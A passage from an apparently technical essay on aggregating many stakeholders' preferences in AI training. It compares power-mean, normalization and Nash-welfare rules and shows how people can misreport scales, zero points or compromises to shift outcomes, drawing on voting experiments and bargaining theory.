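Suppose the developer accepts only scales between 0.1 and 10. When p is negative, both report 0.1, and when p is positive, both report 10. Their reported scales are then equal, so each gets half the prompts. This happens at every finite p below 1 and under maximin. (At p = 1, equal scales give every split the same score, so the rule does not select one.)

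If Ana's true scale is 4 and Ben's is 1, honest reports would give Ana 80% of the prompts at p = 0.5 and 33% at p = −1. If both lie, she gets 50% in either case, the same share the Nash rule would give her if both were honest. Choosing p = −1 therefore doesn't give Ben the extra help the developer intended. If only Ana lies, Ben gets 24% of the prompts instead of the intended 67%.

The choice of p has no effect here because the two sides are the same size. If one person opposes many others and everyone reports the same limit, the reported rewards no longer differ in scale, but p still determines how much that person gets.

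### Why numbers do not protect a low-p rule

Suppose one stakeholder wants the opposite of what 999 others want, and everyone has the same true scale. The table shows the lone stakeholder's share when everyone is honest, and when only that stakeholder misstates their scale, by a factor of ten in the direction that benefits them.

| p | Everyone honest | Lone stakeholder lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
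| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| Maximin | 50% | 91% |

A large population protects against exaggeration at p = 0.5, where the lone stakeholder would have to exaggerate about a millionfold to get half the model. It protects much less at p = −1 and not at all under maximin. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the maximin method of Chakraborty and colleagues is not strategyproof, meaning a labeler can sometimes gain by lying.

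The majority could lie too, but its members have less reason to. At p = −1, the lone stakeholder triples their share by understating their reward tenfold. If one of the 999 tells the same lie while everyone else is honest, the majority's share rises by only about 0.01 percentage points. Anyone who finds lying troublesome or wrong would be unlikely to do it for so small a gain, but all 999 would have to lie to push a lying lone stakeholder back to their honest share of 3.1%.

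Under maximin, one liar in the majority is enough to restore an even split, because only the lowest reported reward on each side matters. The outcome then depends on the most extreme liar on each side, and the other 998 people have no influence.

### Incentives in pooled training

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons without choosing a p also gives people a reason to lie. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

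Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by lying under the Borda count. Suppose 100 people compare every pair of three answers, and 51 of the people rank them A, B, C while 49 rank them B, A, C. A wins 151 comparisons, B wins 149 and C wins none. If three of B's supporters pretend to like A least, A loses three comparisons to C and its total falls to 148. B now comes first with 149, although most people prefer A.

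Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that raters have the same incentive, but they did not test this on people. One of their examples suggests why a rater might feel justified in lying. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of the students who give feedback have high incomes. These students prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Low-income students badly need this information, but an honest choice between two answers counts the same however much is at stake. Low-income students could make the chatbot more likely to mention the grant by ranking the closest competing answers last.

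Setting a low p does not remove this incentive in methods like that of Chakraborty and colleagues. Each group's reward model still pools its members' comparisons, so members can manipulate the group's reward before it enters the power mean.

### How people behave in experiments

Puppe and Rollmann (2021) tested whether people exploit rules like these in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. They asked groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. When the result was the average of the five proposals, only 5.7% of proposals were honest. In rounds where participants knew only their own ideal, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

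Many people also lied in the way that served them best. About 36% of the proposals under averaging exactly matched the strategy that theory predicts, usually by giving all the money to one project. But some of the dishonesty was not strategic. In other groups, which used a rule based on the median, only 19% of proposals were honest, even though honesty was a sensible strategy for nearly everyone as long as the others were honest.

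Discarding extreme reports does not reliably prevent misreporting. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, studied rules that drop the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. They prove that nearly everyone still does best to report the lowest or highest value allowed, unless the rule drops everything except the median. In their laboratory experiment, people with extreme views reported somewhat more honestly as the rule dropped more reports, but they kept misreporting until only the median remained.

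People were more cautious under the Borda count. In Kube and Puppe's *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, committees of three chose among four options, and one member received information about the other two. When this member knew the others' preferences but not their votes, only 11–17% cast a vote that would have won them a better result if the others voted honestly. When the member also knew the actual votes, 50–52% of those who could gain by manipulating did so. Kube and Puppe regard half as an upper limit, since manipulation would be harder in most real elections.

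Without the votes, nearly half of the informed members lied for a different reason. They gave extra points to their second choice, which was already likely to win, to avoid a worse result. An AI rater might likewise overrate an acceptable answer to keep a bad one from winning.

Misstating a scale takes less information than manipulating a Borda count. Ana needs to know only whether p is positive or negative, so people might find this lie more easily. But participants in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment saw the result after every round, while people who rate AI answers may never see how their ratings affected the model. A developer can also keep p secret, which makes lying risky. If Ana understates her rewards tenfold because she believes p is negative, but p is actually 0.5, her share falls from 50% to 9%.

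These experiments show that people will misreport to pull a result toward what they want, but not that they will pretend to be dissatisfied. None of the experiments used a rule that favors the worst-off.

People's use of rating scales also varies for reasons unrelated to strategy. During the 2012 French presidential election, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues asked voters to rate the candidates on several scales, including 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 0 to 20. Rescaling the ratings did not make them match, partly because negative grades had a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* compares that study with a laboratory experiment in which payments determined what participants wanted. In the laboratory, people used the different scales in similar ways. A developer therefore cannot assume that someone with unusually low or widely spread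 ratings is lying, and a test with assigned preferences may miss how people rate things they care about.

### Evidence from AI feedback

There is little evidence that people strategically misreport their preferences when training AI, and most research on the subject assumes that they do. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, for example, models labelers who give false feedback to shift the combined result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem in the field.

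Hao and Duan (2026) write in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that recent studies find workers may misreport their preferences to gain influence or pay. However, the studies they cite include work by Sun and colleagues, who simulated the lies. Hao and Duan's real-world examples come from other settings. Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, and some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claim the background or equipment that better-paid tasks require. The second example is relevant because AI developers also hire people online, but the Mechanical Turk workers lied to get work, not to change what a model does.

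There is better evidence that annotators are inattentive than that they are strategic. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators did not notice when someone swapped their stated preferences. People who miss such a change are probably not planning their answers carefully enough to manipulate a model. But their inattention also makes manipulation by others harder to detect, because deliberately inconsistent answers would look ordinary.

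The risk probably depends on who supplies the feedback. A paid annotator who will never use the model gains little by influencing how it behaves. A company, political group or community that expects to rely on the model has more to gain and can tell its members how to answer.

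## Putting rewards on a common scale before aggregation

If a developer ignores the scales people report and gives everyone the same one, people can't gain by misstating their scale. This step, called normalization, gives Ana and Ben the same even split they get when both lie. It also gives Carla and Dev equal weight, although she chooses more consistently than he does.

The data do not supply a common scale. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *DARC* that learned rewards often have no fixed zero or unit, so the developer has to choose both. Several choices seem fair, but they divide influence among stakeholders differently.

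### Four common scales

In these formulas, u is a person's reward for one option. The minimum, maximum, mean and sum cover all the options the developer considers.

| Method | Scaled reward | Equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (u − min) / (max − min) | The gap between best and worst options |
| Variance | (u − mean) / (standard deviation) | How widely rewards typically vary |
| Total | (u − min) / Σ(u − min) | The average gain over the worst option |
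| Reference model | u − β log E[exp(u/β)] | A kind of average reward under the starting model |

The last method sets only the zero point and leaves each person's unit unchanged. The table illustrates how the other three differ when a model can give six answers. For each of four people, it shows the gap between the rewards for their best and worst answers after scaling.

| Person's original rewards | Range | Variance | Total |
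|---|---|---|---|
| Likes one answer: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.68 | 1 |
| Dislikes one answer: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.68 | 0.20 |
| Likes half: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Mostly neutral: 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.33 |

Scaling everyone's rewards to the same total favors picky people. With six answers, someone who likes only one gets a gap between liked and disliked answers five times as large as someone who dislikes only one. Scaling rewards to equal variance favors people who are neutral about most answers over people who sort them into good and bad.

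Where each method puts zero also matters. Variance scaling sets each person's mean reward to zero, which makes some rewards negative, so a developer who wants a low p must again choose a constant to add to them. Range scaling sets each person's worst option to zero, which gives that person a veto over it when p is 0 or below.

### Relative utilitarianism

In economics, relative utilitarianism means scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and then adding them. The scaled numbers represent preferences over gambles. If Ana rates A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C.

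One argument for the rule starts from Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society all follow the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add an axiom that does. If two people disagree equally strongly about two options and nobody else cares, society should be indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by probability, so Ana's preference for A over B is worth a 40-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her favorite option. With that measure, everyone's 0–1 utilities must have equal weight.

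Another argument starts from Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that society's ranking of two options should depend only on people's preferences between those two. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the strength of preferences count, and proves that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the new list. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from axioms about how a planner trades one person's chance of a favorite option against another's.

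None of these results shows that the gap between best and worst options is the same size for everyone. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their rule treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not, and defend this as an ethical choice. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) list Arrow, Amartya Sen and several others among the critics of 0–1 scaling. One of the critics' examples is a gamble over a dollar. Winning counts as 1 and losing as 0 for both a rich person and a poor one, although the dollar probably matters more to the poor person.

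Fleurbaey and Zuber propose matching people at the poverty line instead of at their best and worst outcomes. Their scale makes a little extra consumption at that line equally valuable for everyone. If people are risk averse, anyone below the line has priority over anyone above it. To copy this, an AI developer would need an agreed standard for a barely adequate answer.

### Equal variance and equal say

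Sen objected that other scales, such as equal totals, are just as symmetrical as 0–1 scaling. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some scales are still better than others. They look for the scale that gives everyone an equal say, and tentatively choose equal variance. They mostly discuss how to weigh competing moral theories, but the mathematics also applies to people.

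They think equal ranges give too much influence to anyone who sorts options into just two classes. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, the difference between lying and not lying under the second theory is as large as the difference between those two extremes under the first, so Sophie should not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

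In their first argument for equalizing variance, they measure a person's say by how far that person is from complete indifference. Someone's utilities for n options are the coordinates of a point in n dimensions. The straight-line distance from that point to the nearest point where all the coordinates are equal is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone an equal say means giving them equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports equal ranges. In their second argument, they consider how much a small increase in someone's weight would improve the expected outcome by that person's own standards. Making this improvement the same for everyone also leads to equal variance.

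### One scale per person or one per prompt

The result also depends on whether the developer scales rewards separately for each prompt. Suppose Ana and Ben value three answers to one prompt like this:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum after range scaling | 1 | 1.09 | 0 |

The model gives Answer 2, so Ana misses out on 10 and Ben gains 1. On a second prompt with the roles reversed, Ben misses out on 10 and Ana gains 1. Each gets a total of 1, when the opposite choices would have given them 10 each. Variance scaling leads to the same two answers. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson finds a similar problem with variance normalization of moral theories, which can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory.

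Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to calculate one scale across all the decisions someone might face. This allows people to have more at stake in some decisions than in others. In the example, Ana and Ben get 10 each. This method is harder to apply because the developer has to know how likely each kind of decision is, but a representative sample of prompts makes it possible to at least estimate this.

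### Scoring relative to a reference model

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that if one reward is lower than the others for every response, maximin training largely ignores the others. To prevent this, they replace each reward r with

r − β log E[exp(r/β)],

where E averages over the reference model's responses to the prompt and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. The subtracted term lies between the reference model's average reward and its highest reward.

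The new score measures how a response's probability would change if a developer trained a separate policy on that reward alone, with the same penalty. The score is positive if the response would become more probable and negative if it would become less probable. Because each policy's probabilities add up to 1, no policy can give every response a lower probability than another policy does. One stakeholder's scores therefore cannot all be lower than another's.

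However, the method does not put people's units on a common scale. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and β = 1. Ana prefers the first by 1 and Ben prefers the second by 10. Ana's new scores are 0.38 and −0.62, and Ben's are −9.31 and 0.69. Maximin training with the penalty then chooses Ana's response 12% of the time. With the original rewards, setting each person's worse response to zero, it would choose hers 73% of the time. Maximin usually favors people with smaller scales, but the adjustment reverses this bias, so Ben would now gain by exaggerating his scale.

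Wang and colleagues also prove that, after this adjustment, the best maximin policy is a weighted geometric mean of policies trained on each reward separately. A developer can therefore combine existing models by searching for the right weights, without further reinforcement learning. They tested this with Qwen 2.5-7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each combined model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the lowest win rate across the three objectives.

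| Penalty | MPO | Maximin training | Equal mixture of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 46.3% | 44.6% | 44.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 53.1% | 46.1% | 50.0% |

MPO had the highest minimum score at both settings, but at β = 0.1 it was still less helpful than the original model. The results also don't show how much the new zero point helped, because the maximin baseline differed from MPO in more than one way. It normalized rewards to equal means and variances, and it learned from existing reward models, while MPO combined models trained directly on preference data.

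### Freezing the scale before training

Alibaba's medical question-answering model uses a version of variance scaling. Its rewards include learned scores for correctness and yes-or-no checks of formatting, and the rewards with the largest numbers would otherwise dominate training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, run the starting model on a set of validation questions before reinforcement learning begins. They record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each reward, and then use

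(r − μ) / σ

throughout training, with a limit on extreme scores (for example, −5 and 5).

The more common approach is to keep updating μ and σ, but then the score of a given response changes as the model improves. Suppose a reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start, so a response with a reward of 4 gets a score of 2. If training raises the mean to 4, the same response gets a score of 0. Xu and colleagues freeze μ and σ because these shifts make training unstable.

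Their rewards measure different qualities of an answer, but freezing the statistics would matter even more if the rewards belonged to different people. If a developer kept resetting everyone's mean to zero, every stakeholder's average score would always be about zero, and an egalitarian rule could not identify who was worst off. With frozen statistics, scores reflect changes during training, but everyone still starts with the same average score, even if the starting model serves a Yoruba speaker badly and an English speaker well. A low p then protects the Yoruba speaker from falling further behind, but does nothing about the original gap.

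Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't guarantee balanced training either. Xu and colleagues tried adjusting the weights during training so that each scaled reward contributed equally to the total. The model learned formatting quickly, so the rule cut its weight. The model then forgot what it had learned, and the cycle repeated. On 100 difficult questions, doctors found 21 severe errors in this model's answers. They found 9 in the answers of a model trained with weights that depended on how far each reward was from its target, how low the model's scores were and how much the rewards overlapped.

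### Manipulation that normalization does not prevent

Nobody can gain by multiplying all their rewards by the same number if the developer then rescales them. But people can still lie about how much they like a compromise. Suppose three people have these true values, already on a 0–1 scale:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Cara | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum if everyone is honest | 1.8 | **2.3** | 1 |
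| Sum if Ana reports 1, 0, 0 | **1.8** | 1.7 | 1 |

Ana's false report makes A win instead of B. Her true reward rises from 0.6 to 1, but Ben's falls from 0.7 to 0 and Cara's from 1 to 0.8, so true total welfare falls from 2.3 to 1.8.

Equal totals make this lie more effective, because Ana can put her whole total on A, which then wins by 1.44 to 0.97. With equal variance the lie narrowly fails, and B wins by 3.99 to 3.97, counting from each person's worst option. But if Ana reports 1, 0 and 0.5, pretending to prefer C to B, A wins by 4.30 to 3.99. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalization that always selects efficient outcomes is open to lying, unless it lets one person decide everything.

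The lie has a different effect at p = 0. If everyone is honest, B is the only option that nobody rates at zero, so only its product is positive. If Ana lies and reports zero for B, all three products are zero and the rule cannot choose between them.

People can also change the result by changing which options set the range. Suppose everyone is honest, but Ben persuades the developer to add an answer D that insults Ana and Cara. For each of them, D is worse than C by five times the gap between their best and worst original answers. Ben also rates D at zero.

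| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 0.97 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.97 | 2.63 | **2.67** | 0 |

Adding D makes the differences among Ana's other scores, and among Cara's, much smaller. Ben's favorite now wins, even though nobody wants D and nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Fleurbaey and Zuber trace this objection to Arrow. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing in advance which options set the range and not letting stakeholders add more.

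A single strong wish can also take up most of someone's scale. Suppose Ella's scale runs from 0, the worst thing she can imagine, to 1, getting everything she wants. She rates going without a cookie at 0.1 and dying at 0.05. If there is one cookie, she gets it, because it is worth 0.9 to her and only 0.2 to Finn. If there is no cookie, her survival is worth only 0.05 to her. Finn finds her irritating and rates her death 0.1 above her survival, so killing her gives the higher total.

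Exaggerating one wish in this way therefore hurts someone who relies on a model for many things, but not a stakeholder who cares about only one decision.

### Lost needs and amplified noise

Normalization can also erase real differences in need. Suppose the kidney patient would lose 100 units of welfare from a wrong answer about food, while two other users would each lose 1 unit from an answer whose tone they disliked. Without scaling, the patient's preference outweighs theirs by 100 to 2. If the developer scales each person's rewards for that prompt to run from 0 to 1, their preferences outweigh the patient's by 2 to 1.

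Putting each user's rewards on one scale across all prompts helps the patient if the other users care more about other things than about tone, because tone then takes up little of their range. But if tone is what matters most to them, it still counts as much as the patient's health. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that people might want to normalize a utility monster's preferences even if they really are stronger than anyone else's. The same scaling reduces the patient's influence. A developer can give the patient a higher fixed priority, but has to justify it with evidence other than the scaled rewards.

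Range scaling can also amplify noise in the estimated rewards of people who hardly care about the outcome. Suppose Gus likes ten answers equally, but the developer's estimates of his rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The highest and lowest estimates will be about 3.1σ apart on average. Range scaling stretches that gap to 1, so random errors count as much as another person's strong preferences. Collecting more labels from Gus doesn't help, because the scaling stretches smaller errors by more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by leaving a completely indifferent person's utilities unscaled, but this exception would almost never apply to Gus because noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal.

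A developer can limit this problem by adding a constant c to the denominator:

(u − min) / (max − min + c).

With c = 0.5, Carla's reward gap of 4.6 becomes 0.90 and Dev's gap of 0.4 becomes 0.45. Carla gets twice Dev's weight, whereas she would get eleven times his weight without scaling and the same weight with full scaling. If σ is small, Gus gets very little weight. But c also restores some of the penalty for choosing erratically and some of the incentive to exaggerate.

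## Why Nash social welfare ignores rescaling, and what it does not prevent

A developer who maximizes Nash social welfare can ignore differences in scale without estimating anyone's range. If each stakeholder i multiplies their reward by a positive constant aᵢ, the product becomes

∏ aᵢuᵢ = (∏ aᵢ) × (∏ uᵢ).

The factor ∏ aᵢ is the same for every policy, so rescaling doesn't change which policy has the highest product. That choice does depend on the zero points of the rewards, whereas the utilitarian choice depends on their scales but not their zero points, and no power mean gives a choice that is independent of both.

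### Doubling and halving one person's scores

*FairFRESH* (Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini, 2026) applies all three rules to a household that shares a pantry. A model predicts how much each member would like each food, and a welfare rule then divides the foods. Predicted scores can differ in scale between members for accidental reasons, such as the model being more confident about someone with a longer history.

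Rescaling one person's scores can change who gets what under both the utilitarian and maximin rules. In a utilitarian example, two people get one food each. The first person values the foods at 0.1 and 0.3, and the second values them at 0.2 and 0.5. The rule gives the better food to the second person, because 0.1 + 0.5 is more than 0.3 + 0.2. If the first person's scores double, that allocation totals 0.7 and the reverse totals 0.8, so the first person gets the better food. In a maximin example, two people divide three foods, with at most two each. The first person values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.02. Maximin gives the first person the second and third foods, but halving that person's scores changes their share to the first and third.

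| Example | Rule | First person's true value, original scores | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two foods, scores doubled | Utilitarian | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Two foods, scores doubled | Nash | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three foods, scores halved | Maximin | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Three foods, scores halved | Nash | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Sathvik and colleagues then rescaled one random member's scores in each of 100 four-person households, assembled from individual respondents to an American diet survey. Doubling the scores changed 35% of assignments under the utilitarian rule and raised that member's true utility by 16%. Halving them changed 41% of assignments under the egalitarian rule and raised the member's true utility by 13%. Under the Nash rule, at most 1.5% of assignments changed, and the rescaled member gained almost nothing. Those changes came from a constant that the method adds to keep the product from being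 zero while some members have no food, and they affected only the order in which members received their first food.

### The theorems behind the rule

The mathematician John Nash proposed the rule in 1950 for bargaining, where every party can reject an agreement and fall back on a known outcome. The rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains Nash's proof that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

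- No other available outcome is better for one party without being worse for another.
- If the problem is symmetric, the parties get equal payoffs.
- Changing the scale or zero point of a party's payoffs, including the payoff of the fallback, doesn't change the agreement.
- If the options shrink but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The proof for two parties starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the fallback gives each party 0 and the Nash choice gives each party 1. No available outcome can then have a total above 2, because some mix of it with the Nash choice would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. We then enlarge the set of outcomes symmetrically to include everything with a total of up to 2. In this larger set, the first two conditions select a payoff of 1 for each party, and the fourth condition implies the same choice in the original set.

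This argument needs the set of payoffs to be convex, meaning that the parties can agree on any mixture of two outcomes. A model can do this by answering some prompts one way and some another, but a group choosing a single statement can do it only by accepting a lottery. Dropping the symmetry condition also allows weighted versions, which raise each party's gain to a fixed power before multiplying, so ignoring scale doesn't settle how much say each person should have.

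Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's bargaining solution into a social welfare function in 1979. They measured everyone's gains from an "origin", which *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) describes as a state from which everyone should be able to improve. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a related result for a developer who can compare the sizes of one person's gains but not gains between people. The developer wants a rule that prefers any change that benefits everyone, and whose ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on other options. Nash welfare is the only rule that qualifies, and even it requires an agreed benchmark for measuring gains.

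The benchmark also determines whether adding an irrelevant option can change the winner. In the earlier example, Ben persuaded the developer to add an insulting answer D, which changed everyone's normalized scores and made his favorite, C, win. With the original zero points, the Nash rule chooses B with or without D. But if the developer resets each person's zero to their worst option, adding D raises C's product to 0.69 and B's to only 0.65, so C wins under the Nash rule too.

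### Lying about the zero point

Suppose Ana and Ben are in total conflict and each has a scale of 1. The model follows Ana on a share x of prompts, so her reward is x and Ben's is 1 − x. If Ana reports x − d, the Nash rule maximizes

(x − d)(1 − x),

which gives her a share of (1 + d)/2. With d = 0.5, her share rises from 50% to 75%. The developer records a reward of 0.25 for each of them and sees a perfectly equal result.

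Ana's lie amounts to claiming that following her on half the prompts would be worth nothing to her. It also works against a crowd. Against N honest opponents, her share is

(1 + Nd)/(N + 1).

With 100 opponents, she gets 1% of the model if she reports honestly, 11% if she uses d = 0.1, and just over half if she uses d = 0.5. Multiplying her rewards by a million would not have increased her share.

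Ben can respond by subtracting a constant e from his own rewards, which changes Ana's share to (1 + d − e)/2. If d and e are equal, each still gets half, as long as d + e is less than 1. If each subtracts 0.6, no split gives both a positive reported reward, so the rule has no valid split to choose.

This is a practical problem when rewards are learned from comparisons, because comparisons don't set a zero. That protects the developer in one respect, because Ana cannot use comparisons to report x − d. She would need to state a zero another way, such as by rating answers on a scale or marking them as acceptable or unacceptable. But with only comparisons, the developer has to choose the zero and can create the same 75–25 split by accident.

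### Using a fixed reference policy

A developer can set the zero by measuring each person's gain over a reference policy. If Ana multiplies her rewards by a and adds b, her reported gain is

(au + b) − (au₀ + b) = a(u − u₀),

where u is her reward from the new policy and u₀ is her reward from the reference. The constant b cancels, and the Nash rule ignores a. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, uses this approach to assign objects to people, with a uniformly random assignment as the reference.

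Ana can then move the zero only by overstating how much she likes the reference policy's answers compared with other answers. Suppose the developer uses the starting model as the reference, and that model follows Ana on 30% of prompts, follows Ben on 10%, and pleases neither of them on the rest. If both report honestly, Ana gets 60% of the prompts and Ben gets 40%. If Ana claims that the starting model is worth 0.5 to her, her share rises to 70%.

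The result under honest reporting also favors Ana, because the reference policy already served her better. Using an existing model as the zero point would likewise preserve an English speaker's advantage over a Yoruba speaker. Other settings have a more neutral zero. Sathvik and colleagues use an empty plate, and Pagano and Schlenga study people forming groups, where being alone is worth zero to everyone. The closest equivalent for a language model may be refusing to answer, but some people would prefer a refusal to many of the answers others want.

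A reference can also leave no way to make everyone better off. If the starting model already divides every prompt between Ana and Ben, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the rule keeps the existing split, however unequal it is.

### Lying about a compromise

A stakeholder can also report the scale and zero point honestly but lie about the options in between. Suppose Ana values her favorite answer at 1 and Ben's favorite at 0, and Ben values them the other way around. A compromise is worth 0.7 to each of them. With honest reports, the Nash rule always chooses the compromise. If Ana says it is worth only 0.4 to her, the rule chooses her favorite a sixth of the time to make up for her apparent loss. Her true reward rises to 0.75 and Ben's falls to 0.58.

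This lie is risky because if Ana reports valuing the compromise at less than 0.3, the rule switches to alternating between the two favorites, and both people end up with 0.5. To avoid this, she has to know roughly how much Ben likes the compromise. Lying about the zero point works without that knowledge, as long as Ben is honest.

Aldridge gives a worked example of a profitable lie about relative values in a matching system. Two people must share out two objects, each with two features. The system scales everyone's reported preferences to the same overall length, so nobody can gain by exaggerating their scale. It then reduces each person and each object to a single score and matches them in order. Both people prefer the second object. If both report honestly, the second person gets it, and the first gets an object worth 6.041 to them. If the first person overstates how much they care about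 the second feature, they get the second object instead, which is worth 6.378 to them. The second person's value then falls from about 6.36 to 4.83, a loss more than four times as large as the first person's gain.

That lie exploits a shortcut in Aldridge's system, which maximizes Nash welfare only for simplified scores. A single score leaves out part of what people want. An exact Nash rule with the same random reference could not have chosen either assignment, because each leaves someone worse off than average. But Ana's lie about the compromise shows that exact maximization can be manipulated too.

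### False zeros as vetoes

The most extreme lie about an option is to call it worthless. Suppose 100 people must choose between two drafts of a statement. Draft A is worth 1 to one person and 0.1 to each of the others. Draft B is worth 0.9 to that person and 1 to each of the others. If everyone reports honestly, B wins. If that one person reports zero for B, the product of B's scores is zero and A wins, so the liar gains 0.1 and the other 99 people lose 0.9 each.

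Adding a small constant to every reward weakens this veto. With a constant of 0.01, the lie would fail here, and it could succeed only if A reduced the reward of each of the other 99 people by less than about 5%. But the constant also moves the zero point, which makes the rule slightly sensitive to scale again.

Honestly reported zeros can also lead the Nash rule to choose an outcome with a lower total. Pagano and Schlenga describe four people choosing how to form groups. One arrangement is worth 4 to two of them and nothing to the other two, while another is worth 1 to everyone. The Nash rule rejects the first arrangement, although its total is twice as high. Some people would welcome that result, but its merit depends on whether the two zeros mean real deprivation or just indifference.

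### What bargaining theory says about lying

Economists studied lying under the Nash rule long before AI developers used the rule. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. If the candidate's payoff is t and the EU's is 1 − t, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. Doubling the EU's payoffs doesn't change the tariff. But if the candidate has diminishing returns, with a payoff of √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. The candidate can raise it back to 1/2 by claiming that its payoff is t.

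Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, credits the general result to Yakar Kannai (1977) and to Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979). If everyone knows how each party ranks the options, each party does best to report the least diminishing returns that the rules allow, whatever the other reports. When there is one good to divide, both parties report constant returns and split it equally. Their real differences in diminishing returns then have no effect on the outcome, much as real differences in scale have none when p is above zero and parties exaggerate their scales.

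With several goods and private preferences, parties can also lie about which goods they want, and no single report is best in every case. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proves that this game still has some attractive stable outcomes, where neither party would gain by changing its report alone. These outcomes match what would happen if the two parties had equal budgets and bought goods at market prices according to their true preferences. But the proof doesn't guarantee that people will find one of them.

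Later work bounds how much one person can gain by lying. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets on a common supply of goods. For many kinds of preferences, including the three in the table, equal budgets lead to the same allocation as the Nash rule. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) lists upper bounds on the factor by which a person can increase their true utility by lying.

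| Preferences | Largest gain in a Fisher market |
|---|---|
| Linear: each unit of a good adds a fixed value | 2 times |
| Leontief: goods are useful only in fixed proportions | 2 times |
| Cobb–Douglas: a fixed share of the budget goes to each good | About 1.44 times |

These bounds depend on a fixed zero, which is the value of receiving nothing in the market, and on a shared supply of goods. If people instead bring their own goods to trade, the paper lists no finite bound for linear or Leontief preferences.

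### Paying for honesty with part of the allocation

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, remove the incentive to lie by withholding some of what people would receive. Their partial allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. Find the Nash allocation from everyone's reports.
2. For each person, find the Nash allocation that the others would have without that person.
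3. Give the person a fraction of their share from step 1. The fraction is the product of the others' values in step 1 divided by the product of their values in step 2.

The more a person's presence reduces the value other people get, the smaller the fraction of their own share that person keeps. Ana's true value for what she keeps is her true value for her full share times the fraction she keeps. This equals the product of her true value for the full share and everyone else's values, divided by a number that her report cannot change. The Nash rule maximizes that product when Ana tells the truth, so she cannot gain by lying.

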